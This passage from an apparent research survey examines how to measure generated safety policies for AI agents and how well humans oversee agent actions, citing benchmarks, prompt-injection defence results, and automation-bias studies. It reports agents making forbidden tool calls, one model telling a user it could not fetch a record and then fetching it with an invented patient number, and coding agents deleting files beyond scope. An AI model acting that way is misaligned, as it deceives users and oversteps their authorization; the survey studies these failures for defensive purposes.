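Precision and recall both depend on how people count. A generator could raise its precision by splitting one good rule about outside email into five narrower ones. A list with high recall could still omit the rule that protects the user's medical appointment. Reviewers can reduce these problems by counting each hazard once and naming any serious omissions.

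The policy should be measured separately, because a correct prohibition can be translated into faulty code. Its under-blocking rate is the share of forbidden actions it lets through, and its over-blocking rate is the share of acceptable actions it stops or flags. Yan's mapper has error rates of this kind, 14% and 4%, measured on tools.

As with CHABADA's flagged apps, most alarms can be false when violations are rare. If 10 of an agent's 1,000 calls are forbidden, a policy with 10% under-blocking and 4% over-blocking blocks nine forbidden calls and about 40 acceptable ones.

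Expert rules can flag safe runs or miss unsafe ones. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested such rules on runs that people had labeled safe or unsafe. The rules for a coding agent caught 37 of 38 unsafe runs but also flagged 31 safe ones. The rules for a simulated household robot flagged no safe runs but missed 35 of 52 unsafe ones. A single combined score would not show that the coding rules need loosening and the household rules need tightening.

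Reports do not always make clear which measure they use. *AgentSpec* (2025), the source of those expert rules, also tested rules written by a language model. It introduces the result, 95.56%, as precision, but then describes it as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped, which would be recall.

### Why nobody can measure recall directly

Measuring recall requires a complete list of what the agent must not do, and if that list already existed, the generator would be unnecessary. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) make the same point about safety tests in *Who Tests the Testers?*, arguing that the possible unsafe scenarios are unlimited and that two cases that look alike may have different causes.

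Researchers can calculate recall when they start from a known policy. In *Generation, Not Selection* (2026), a language model tried to recover nine access rules from logs. In one trial it recovered eight exactly. The log was consistent with both the ninth rule and a broader one that allowed a request the original denied. The trial still received a recall score of 1.00, evidently because the score accepts near matches. A near match to a prohibition can permit an action that the prohibition was meant to block.

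Without a known policy, researchers have to use substitutes for the complete list.

### Human labels and executable tests

One substitute is a reference list written by people. For *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), three people with security expertise independently judged whether the user's instructions permitted each action. All three agreed in 93% of cases overall, and agreement ranged from 86% to 100% by domain. With this much disagreement, a difference of one or two percentage points between generators is weak evidence that one is better. The study kept the alternative readings as well as the final labels, so readers can check how much the results depend on disputed cases.

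The reliability of labels also depends on the evidence the labelers had. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) tested a system that predicts from an MCP tool's description how an attacker might plant instructions in its output. When the human evaluators also had only the description, the comparison showed whether they agreed with the system but not whether its predictions were correct. Agreement fell after the evaluators read the source code, and on 97 of the tools the system's labels matched the code-based judgments 69.8% of the time on average. A test of generated prohibitions should therefore include some tools that the reviewers have run or whose code they have read.

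Reviewers can reject a bad prohibition more easily than they can notice a missing one. To help measure recall, they should write their own list before they see the generator's.

Executable tests check what happened instead of relying on opinions about a rule. *Same Operation, Different Permission* uses separate programs to verify an action's effects by inspecting database records, account balances and signatures, and the software that enforces the decision has no access to the correct answer. A test suite detects only the harms that someone wrote a check for. Tests also have to measure whether the agent finishes its work, as AuthBench does, because a policy that blocks every call would otherwise get a perfect safety score.

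### Planted violations

A tester can also create a known number of dangers and count how many the generator finds. For example, the tester could start with 40 harmless tools, add one that empties the calendar, and check whether the new specification restricts it. To check the tests themselves, the tester could delete one rule from the policy at a time. If every test still passes after a deletion, none of them covers that rule.

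The tester has to confirm that the generator found the planted danger, not a different one. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) describes an experiment with 553 faults planted in the evidence for research claims. A fixed program found all of them, while a language model given the same evidence missed 211. In 127 of those misses, the model correctly rejected the claim but for a different reason. Counting only rejected claims would have scored those 127 faults as found.

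Planted dangers measure recall only for the kinds of danger the tester thought of. *Four Ledgers, Not One Score* (2026), which concerns errors in biomedical text, adds that confirming planted errors provides no evidence about a detector's own findings. Errors that reviewers add to the detector's list can be counted as its misses only if the search for misses was documented and sufficiently complete.

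Random sampling is a practical way to search. *MCPHunt* (2026) examined 698 runs in which an agent had read sensitive data and an automatic detector had found no leak. The researchers picked 150 at random and had a language model read every outgoing message. If such a sample contained no leaks, the true rate could still be about 2%, or roughly 14 of the 698 runs.

### Comparing independent generators

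Comparing the outputs of two generators can give an estimate of how many forbidden behaviors both missed. The method, capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals, and software engineers use it to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection. The more two inspectors' findings overlap, the fewer defects probably remain.

Suppose generator A finds n₁ valid prohibitions, generator B finds n₂, and m appear on both lists. If B is as likely to find a prohibition that A found as any other, then B's share of A's list should equal its share of the unknown total N:

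m / n₁ ≈ n₂ / N, so N ≈ n₁ · n₂ / m

With 12 prohibitions from A, 10 from B and 8 shared:

N ≈ 12 × 10 / 8 = 15

Together, the generators found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different prohibitions, one fewer than the estimated total of 15. A's estimated recall is 12/15, or 80%, and the combined list's is 14/15, or 93%.

The estimate depends heavily on which differently worded prohibitions the reviewers treat as the same. If they matched only six, it would rise to 20. Small samples also make the estimate unreliable. *Context Engineering* (2026) applies a corrected formula to a case in which one reviewer found nothing and the other found 12 problems. The formula gives a total of 12, which implies that nothing is missing, although there was no overlap from which to estimate what both reviewers missed. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) puts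 the minimum for suitable estimates at four inspectors.

A larger problem is that both generators may miss the same prohibitions. Suppose the calendar agent needs ten more prohibitions based on facts that its declarations omit, such as the company's rule about board meetings. Neither generator can find them, so n₁, n₂ and m stay the same and the estimate is still 15. The true total is now 25, so the recall of the combined list is 14/25, or 56%, rather than the estimated 93%.

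The estimate can be too low even if both generators are capable of finding every prohibition. Suppose there are ten obvious prohibitions, which each generator finds 90% of the time, and ten obscure ones, which each finds 20% of the time. On average, each generator finds 11 prohibitions and they share 8.5, so the estimate is about 14 instead of 20. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions of the method that account for some bugs being harder to find, but these versions still cannot count prohibitions that no generator could find.

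*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. These were errors on test questions rather than omissions from a list, but they are a good reason to doubt that two generators are independent. Capture-recapture is therefore most useful as a warning that much is missing, which low overlap suggests, because high overlap does not show that a list is complete.

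Chen, Yan and colleagues instead test rules against newly generated scenarios. Their program, SafeAudit, turns existing safety tests into rules, adds them to the agent's instructions, and generates new scenarios from the agent's tools. The "uncovered rate" is the share of these scenarios that still end unsafely. For email tasks, it was 56.4% with GPT-4o mini as the agent but 9.8% with GPT-5. The researchers attribute GPT-5's lower rate partly to its ability to extend rules to new cases. The measure therefore depends on both what the rules cover and how well the agent applies them. Enforcing the rules with separate software would help distinguish these two effects.

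### Turning prohibitions into tests of agents

A prohibition becomes a test when someone writes a check for the forbidden action and sets up a task in which the agent could take it. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, did this with 20 checks, one for each tool in four areas: finance, healthcare, education and law. Each check is a short program that reads the name and inputs of a call and returns "violation" or "no violation". The checks look for four things:

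- a request for protected data, such as `include_phi=True` in a call for a patient's record
- a missing or fake authorization, such as an approval ticket that reads "skip_approval"
- personal or privileged information in a text input, or an unapproved outside recipient
- words that suggest evasion, such as "bypass"

The benchmark has 2,304 prompts. Each request comes in three matched versions: an ordinary chat without tools, a version with tools, and a version with tools and added pressure. Gupta and colleagues could therefore count how often a model refused a harmful request in chat but made a forbidden call when it had tools. The table shows the results without added pressure:

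| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Harmful requests with an unsafe call | Unsafe calls among requests refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 54% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 35% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 29% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% | 13% |
| Command R7B | 67% | 11% | 10% |

In one case, Gemma told the user that it could not retrieve a patient's record without an access request, then made the call anyway with a patient number it had invented. Refusals in chat are a poor guide to what these models do with tools, although all five are small or older. Command R7B's low rate is less reassuring than it looks because it called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

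The checks fired on 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs with tools, depending on the model, which roughly measures false alarms. Gupta and colleagues do not report how many violations the checks missed. A search for "bypass", for example, might miss a request to "get around" a rule. The tools also make violations unusually easy to detect. The calendar agent's `send_email`, by contrast, has no input that marks a message as private, so a similar check could not have detected the leak to Bob.

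In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) check the effects of an agent's actions as well as its tool calls. They count an action as out of scope if the user did not authorize it and it either changes something or reads a sensitive location. In one task, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains trash, project files and the only copy of some production passwords. Deleting the trash completes the task, but deleting the passwords triggers a "trap", a fixed check for a forbidden action.

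The measurement requires thorough logging, since any action missing from the log is missing from the result. One program records shell commands. Another reads the agent's event stream, because the built-in tools for reading and editing files do not go through the shell. The software also compares all files before and after each run. Changes to a remote service can still go unrecorded.

Each task also has to distinguish careful agents from careless ones. Qu and colleagues' validator considers three scripted runs, which are cautious, moderate and overeager. If T is the set of traps that a run triggers, a task passes only if:

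T(cautious) ⊆ T(moderate) ⊆ T(overeager), and T(cautious) ≠ T(overeager)

An agent must also be able to finish the task without triggering any trap. This requirement is sensible, but there is little evidence that the validator works as a filter. Of 505 candidate tasks, five were duplicates and the validator accepted the other 500.

About 7,500 runs with four coding products produced these rates of out-of-scope behavior for the three models that all four products used:

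| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Rates differed greatly between products even when they used the same model. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, had the lowest rates. It also completed slightly more tasks than the others, so its low rates were not a result of doing less.

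Stating the limits in the prompt reduced out-of-scope behavior. On 76 matched tasks, Claude Code running GLM-4.6 went out of scope in 17.1% of runs when the prompt did not say what the user had agreed to, and in none when it did. The difference was only 2.6 percentage points in the main benchmark, where other features of the tasks also varied, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. A tester who copies the prohibitions into the agent's prompt is measuring whether the agent follows written limits, not whether it can infer them.

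Qu and colleagues had two people recheck 50 runs. Measured against their judgments, the traps had a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 1.00. The recall is weak evidence because the annotators had little chance of finding a violation that the traps had missed. They saw the start of the prompt, the automatic verdict and the triggered traps, but not the full log.

These benchmarks measure agents, and a low violation rate can mean either that the agent behaved well or that the checks missed violations. A tester can measure a specification by running the same agent with and without the policy and scoring both sets of runs with checks that someone else wrote.

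### Freezing the policy before the test

An author who can change a policy after seeing the test results can fix each failure until the score is perfect. The score then no longer predicts how the policy will handle new cases. In the *AutoSpec* experiments, the coding agent's rules had an F1 score of 0.480 after tuning with one method, compared with 0.698 for the original expert rules. Ma, Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to rules that fit the tuning examples too closely.

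Their own method scored much higher, at 0.980 for the coding agent and 0.933 for the robot. They describe both as results on new runs, but the robot result covers all 52 unsafe runs in that dataset. The safer figures to use are 0.957 and 0.842, from a separate experiment that held back 30% of the runs.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AgentCap*, wrote a policy for each area of AgentDojo from the tool schemas and the descriptions of the user tasks, and made no changes in response to the results. Each policy lists the purposes for which the agent may use each tool, the calls that must come first, and the inputs that need a trusted source. It would block a payment if the recipient's name appeared only in a document written by an outsider.

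On 949 AgentDojo runs with planted attacks, the frozen policies cut the attack success rate from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. Without attacks, the policies reduced task completion by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 points with GPT-5.4. On a second benchmark, InjecAgent, the attack success rate with GPT-4o fell from 23.2% to 8.6%.

Because the policies stayed fixed, the remaining attacks show what the policy writers had overlooked. Some used inputs that the policy did not restrict, and others entered through a data field that nobody had marked as untrusted. The rest were meant only to change the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls cannot prevent.

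With GPT-4o, agents under attack completed 74.9% of their tasks using AgentCap and 59.6% using Progent's generated policies, which often blocked legitimate inputs that the generator had not anticipated. But Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao had read the descriptions of the test tasks when they wrote AgentCap's policies, so the policies might do worse on unfamiliar requests. Holding back some tasks until the policies are frozen would measure this. Because people wrote these policies, the result also doesn't show how well a model could generate them from declarations alone.

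### When one model does everything

Suppose the same model writes the prohibitions, the tests and the verdicts, and it wrongly assumes that `update_event` never sends email. It writes no prohibition against unwanted notifications and no test that would trigger them, so it finds no violation and the incomplete specification gets a perfect score.

*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues that using a model's judgment to justify judgments of the same kind is circular, and that a better model cannot fix this. The objection is fair when the judge has only the declarations that the generator read, but it goes too far when the judge has independent evidence, such as a mail server's log.

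Models may also favor their own work, though the evidence is mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), all eight models tested ranked their own medical answers higher than other models did, by an average of 1.22 places. But *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four earlier studies and attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured favoritism to the judges' uncertainty. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which compares model judges with programs that score tool calls, GPT-5.4 did not unusually favor its own calls overall. But some prohibitions depend on the order of calls, and GPT-5.4 overrated its own accuracy on the sequence of calls by 17.2 percentage points, compared with at most 0.8 for other models.

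Shared mistakes are probably a bigger problem than favoritism. In *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), a language model asked to review software requirements almost always missed correctness problems. Using a second model to write the tests, as Reparo does, helps only where the two models make different mistakes. A stronger safeguard is to use different evidence, such as real incidents, the tool's code, or records of what changed during a run.

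### What a claim of usefulness should report

Anyone who claims that a generated specification is useful should report at least these figures, with counts as well as percentages:

| Figure | Details needed to interpret it |
|---|---|
| Precision | How many prohibitions reviewers judged, and whether they had only the declarations |
| Recall on a named reference list | Who wrote the list, from what evidence, and which serious prohibitions the generator missed |
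| Under-blocking | Results for a frozen policy on tasks its author had not seen |
| Over-blocking | Separate rates for acceptable actions that the policy blocks and those it sends to a person |
| Task completion | Results for the same agent with and without the policy |
| Missed violations | The number found in a random sample of runs that passed every check |
| Stability | How much the other figures vary when the generator runs again on the same declarations |

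The report should also name the person or model that wrote the rules, the tests and the verdicts. It should give the same figures for a simple alternative, such as asking the user before every call to a tool not marked read-only. If the generated specification does no better, the generator has only added more rules to review.

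## How carefully people approve

Most of the systems described so far leave the final decision to a person. Progent prompts the user before it widens a policy, ActGov gives the finished policy to an administrator, and AWS expects the document's owner to judge whether the code matches the intent. These arrangements add little if the person approves as a matter of routine, without judging what they are approving.

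### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it adequately. Much of the early research concerned aviation. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students at a simple flight simulator. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and several gauges for 100 events that required them to press a button. Half the students also had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response, but it missed six events and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could make mistakes and that the map and gauges were always right.

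Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although they could have caught each one by glancing at the gauges or map. Overestimating the aid's reliability does not explain these errors, since the students estimated on average that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%.

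Even so, students who had the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, also found both benefits and harms in a systematic review of 74 studies, most of which reported that decision aids improved performance. Goddard pooled four medical studies that measured the effect of wrong advice. Clinicians who saw the wrong advice made the corresponding error in 54% of cases, compared with 42% for those who did not. After weighting the studies, Goddard estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%, with a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 44%.

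Expertise reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

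In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey traced automation bias largely to people with several tasks giving less attention to the one a machine seems to be handling. They concluded that the bias affects experts and teams as well as novices, and that instructions do not prevent it. Skitka's second experiment, with 144 students, fits the conclusions about teams and instructions. Neither adding a second crew member nor displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid made a difference to either kind of error.

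### Wrong items and missing items

Skitka distinguishes commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, from omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not mention it. Someone reviewing a generated specification can make both. They can approve a wrong prohibition, such as a ban on emailing anyone after moving a meeting, or fail to notice that the generator left out a necessary one.

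Suppose a generator gives the calendar agent's user this list to approve:

1. The agent must not email anyone who is not attending the event.
2. The agent must not change an event that someone else organized.
3. The agent must not change an event that has already started.
4. The agent must not send an attendee more than one message about the same change.

All four rules are sensible, and a careful reader could agree with each of them. But none of them stops the agent from telling Bob about the user's medical appointment because he is attending the meeting that moved. A reader can check a listed rule with a yes-or-no judgment, but to notice a missing one they have to work out what could go wrong without a prompt. A tidy list also gives the impression that someone has already thought through what could go wrong.

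In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed how hard it is to notice what a list leaves out. They gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked them to estimate how often each was to blame. The last category was "all other problems." Some people saw a version with several major causes removed. Their estimates for "all other problems" should have been about six times as high as those of people who saw the full diagram, but they were only about twice as high. Experienced mechanics made a similar mistake.

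The clearest measurements of how people are affected when an aid fails to warn them come from medicine. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, gave 120 senior medical students nine short cases each. Every case listed medicines to prescribe, one of which was clearly unsafe for that patient. In some cases, the software warned about the unsafe medicine. In others, it missed the unsafe medicine and gave a false warning about a safe one. In the rest, the students knew they would get no warnings. They could always look up any medicine in a standard reference, and were instructed to double-check the alerts against it.

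| Software | Unsafe medicine missed | Safe medicine wrongly left out |
|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct warning | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| No warning about the unsafe medicine, false alarm about a safe one | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The students were much worse at finding an error when the software had overlooked it than when they had no software. The false alarm may have contributed, since a student who had dealt with one warning could feel that the problem was solved. A generated specification can have the same effect, because a reviewer who has corrected one bad rule may feel that they have checked enough.

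These figures also indicate when an imperfect list is better than none. Suppose that people reviewing a specification behaved like the students, and that the generator's recall was 80%. They would then miss:

0.80 × 8.3% + 0.20 × 77.8% ≈ 22%

That is less than half of the 49.1% that the students missed without help. At these rates, an aid reduces the number of missed dangers if it catches more than about 41% of all dangers. But the generator would have left out about 70% of the dangers that people still miss. The rates come from students and drug alerts, so the exact figures will not transfer. The calculation still illustrates how a generated list can make people safer on average while making its gaps harder to see.

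Well-written text from a language model may make this problem worse than a bare warning on a screen would. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls that concern plausible but notes that the studies it reviewed did not test it directly. The argument about missing items does not depend on it, since the students overlooked errors without any persuasive prose.

Warning people about the bias seems to reduce only one of the two errors, following wrong instructions. In Skitka's second experiment, students with ordinary training followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong instructions, while students who had learned about both kinds of error followed 2.59. Learning about the errors had no effect on how many unannounced events they missed.

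### Anthropic's trial of permission prompts

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked the user to approve each potentially risky action. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a controlled trial of how well people do this. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

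The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time (143 of 1,053). An automated check, in which a language model judges each action, blocked 89% of the same commands (937), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six commands that the check had allowed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the share stopped only slightly, to 89.6% (943).

The share of dangerous commands that testers stopped also fell during the session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The check's rate did not change. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic does not report whether it chose the timing at random. People who approve quickly may be more likely to reach 50 prompts, which would exaggerate the decline.

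The company was testing its own product, and it published the results in its announcement that the automated check would be the default. The testers were working outside their own projects, so they had no code or data of their own to lose. Some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. But people who know they are being evaluated usually try harder. The announcement does not list the dangerous commands, so readers cannot judge how obvious they were. Even if people caught three times as many such commands in their own work, they would still miss more than half.

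The 89% figure may overstate how well the check works. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes a test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that the researchers examined, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent, for example by reading "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a project's history. A planted command has nothing to do with the task, so it is easier to tell that the user did not consent to it. Both posts still recommend that people review high-stakes changes to infrastructure themselves.

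Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use, up from the 93% in the earlier post. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because most commands are safe. If one command in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. The trial is better evidence of careless approval because the right answer was always to refuse.

Many users also seem to prefer not to review commands at all. By June 2026, 62% of users had either told the software to stop asking about shell commands or used a mode that skips permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

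Users treat plans differently, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents for approval before starting work. A plan arrives once, covers a lot of later work and is about what the user wants, which may explain the closer attention. But users can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the figure does not measure how well they spot dangers.

### A game with many more threats

People did much better in a browser game that Alex Wauters, a software developer, made about the same job. The player approves or denies a coding agent's commands against the clock and loses points for approving threats or blocking safe commands. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analyzed 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays. The two studies differ in several ways:

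| | Anthropic's trial | Browser game |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands | One per session | About 34% of all commands |
| What people knew | Someone was evaluating them | Some commands were threats, and finding them was the point |
| Main activity | A coding task | Judging commands |
| Time pressure | None reported | A countdown |
| Threats missed | 86% | About a third |

Some of the players' success came from blocking too much. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Players blocked one routine command, which clears old build files, 45% of the time. At the other extreme, 7% of players approved everything.

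Players missed only 12% of blatantly destructive commands but 35% of those that read files outside the agent's task, such as stored passwords. The threat they missed most often was `npm run analyze`, which runs a script defined elsewhere in the project. The game displayed the script, including the part that sent data to an outside server, just above the prompt. Nearly 65% of players still approved the command.

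The studies' results may differ because threats were rare in the trial and common in the game. Research on visual search supports this explanation. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images, much as baggage screeners look for weapons. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything seem to give up sooner and become more willing to answer "nothing there".

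In that experiment, rarity multiplied the odds of a miss by nearly six. If it had the same effect on permission prompts, the game's miss rate of about a third would rise to about 74%, which would account for most of the gap. This is only a rough plausibility check, because judging a command is a different task from searching a picture.

It is still a hypothesis that rarity explains the gap. Neither study varied the share of threats, and the other differences in the table could matter as much. For instance, players were looking for threats, while the testers had code to write. Rarity also cannot explain why, after a short warm-up, players missed more threats toward the end of a session, since threats remained common throughout. Wauters suggests that fatigue or the stress of the countdown could be responsible. A direct test would show similar people the same kinds of commands and vary only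 the share that were dangerous.

Real work is closer to the trial in this respect, since most developers will rarely see a dangerous command. If the hypothesis is right, a safer agent would make its reviewers less likely to catch the dangerous actions that remain.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from approving one request after another. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that the damage goes beyond tiredness.

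The argument is that someone using an agent has to judge its plan, its choice of tools and the possible consequences of each step while also doing their own work. The agent produces this material faster than anyone can read it, so people fall back on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Over time, they also do less of the underlying work themselves and lose some of the skill and background knowledge they would need to recognize a mistake. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

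Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers may treat users' approvals as evidence that an agent did well and train the next version on them. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favor confident plans that are easy to skim, and people will approve those even less carefully.

Critics could reply that people will adapt, just as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission to act, often partway through a long series of steps. They agree that better explanations and logs would help, but note that a tired person may not read those either.

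The case for fatigue is convincing, and the decline in Anthropic's trial fits it. The evidence for lasting loss of skill is weaker, because much of it comes from other kinds of AI use, such as essay writing, or from developers' own accounts. The feedback loop is a prediction, and Mitchell and colleagues describe it as a potential loop.

The loop could be especially harmful for a program that generates prohibitions. Reviewers can reject only the rules that are on the list, so a developer who tuned the generator to maximize approvals would reward it for leaving out any prohibition that someone might dispute.

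### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation. They must also be able to remain aware that people may trust its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

These obligations do not apply yet. An amending regulation that took effect on July 27 postponed them from their original start date of August 2, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, in fields such as education and employment, and August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. An agent that screens job applicants would probably fall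 under the 2027 date, while a personal calendar agent would probably not count as high-risk.

The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes the Act for putting the duty to enable awareness of automation bias mainly on the companies that provide AI systems. A system's design and the conditions in which people use it also cause this bias, and the organization that deploys the system controls many of those conditions. The analysis also finds the duty hard to enforce.

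In Skitka's training study, students who knew about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions but missed just as many unannounced events. A company could therefore make its reviewers aware of the bias, which is an aim of Article 14, without making them any better at noticing a missing prohibition.

### From single actions to a whole specification

The trial, the game and the aviation experiments all concern single actions or events. None of them had anyone read a complete set of prohibitions and approve it once. *Bias in the Loop* comes somewhat closer. In that study, 2,784 people checked values that an AI had extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions, and could accept or flag each one. This resembles checking a generated list of rules one by one, but it does not test whether people notice a missing item.

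Some causes of poor review should be weaker when a person approves a specification once. The reviewer has not just clicked through 50 similar prompts and can set aside time for the review. Errors in a draft may also be more common than dangerous commands in everyday use. If a quarter of the rules are wrong, as in the earlier example of 16 prohibitions, the reviewer will find some quickly and have a reason to keep looking. Users' frequent rejection of plans is also encouraging, although it shows only that people are willing to disagree with something they have read.

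These advantages apply mainly to wrong rules. The prescribing experiment is the best guide to missing rules, because neither fatigue nor rarity can easily explain its results. The students had only nine cases, every case contained an error, and they had been told to check. They still missed 78% of the errors that the software didn't flag. Their task also resembled approving a specification, since they worked through a short list with software that seemed to have checked it already. A person who approves a generated specification once, calmly and with plenty of time, could easily overlook a missing rule in the same way.

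In one respect, a specification is also harder to review than a command. A prompt shows a particular action, such as an email to Bob with its full text, and the user may recognize the private detail. A rule that allows email to attendees covers messages nobody has written yet, so the reviewer has to imagine the harmful one. The rule's effects may also depend on something outside it. Permission to use `update_event` looks harmless to a reader who does not know that the calendar service may email every attendee, just as `npm run analyze` looked harmless to players who did not read the script.

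A mistake in a specification also lasts longer than the approval of one dangerous command, which permits only one action. If a user approves a specification that lacks a rule, the gap remains on every later run. The missing rule doesn't interrupt anyone's work, so the user may not learn of it until the agent has done some harm.

Reviewers may also have to give approval more than once. If the generator produces a new specification whenever a server changes its tools, the reviewer will see many versions nearly identical to the last. Most changes will be harmless, and the reviewer will have approved all the earlier ones. Reviewing will then be much like answering permission prompts, which makes the testers' record after 50 prompts a more relevant warning.

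## Standing rules and review designs

With a standing rule, such as "never delete anything", a person decides once, in advance, and software applies the decision to every call. In a preregistered study in August 2026, Yan found that people who set their own rules let more overreach through than people who approved every action separately. Anthropic's trial suggests, though, that people who approve actions one at a time often do so without checking.

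### A test of rules set in advance

The study covered 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the user's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet or reading the user's private messages. Everyone saw the same plain descriptions of the actions, but each person worked under one of three designs:

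- Under per-action approval, the participant allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- Under automatic review, a language model had judged each action beforehand. It let eight run and sent ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions.
- Under standing rules, the participant first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five required actions, such as adding the trip to the calendar, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

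| | Per-action approval | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjusting for the actions and their order, Yan estimated that standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.1 to 32.1. The gap between standing rules and automatic review was 14.5 points, but it was not statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. Most required actions still ran under every design.

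Participants saw about seven fewer prompts each under standing rules than under per-action approval, but their total time was not reliably lower once Yan counted the time spent setting the rules. They reported high control under all three designs, so feeling in control did not indicate better protection.

### Most rules postponed the decision

The 35 people with standing rules set 140 of them and chose "ask" for 114. Between them, they faced 245 overreach actions:

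| Rule | Times chosen | Overreach actions covered | Ran | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 114 | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Allow | 10 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 16 | 31 | 0 | 31 |

A person had therefore approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran. The "never" rules blocked 31 overreach actions but also 11 required ones. If everyone had chosen "never" for all four categories, the software would have blocked all the overreach but also six of the 11 required actions, including the ride to the airport.

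Both actions in the private information category were overreach, so a "never" rule would not have blocked any legitimate action. Participants could not know this in advance, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask". They then approved 32 of the 46 resulting requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that permission decisions depend on the scope, risk, task and environment. A user setting a rule for a whole category does not yet know these details, which may help explain why people avoid firm rules.

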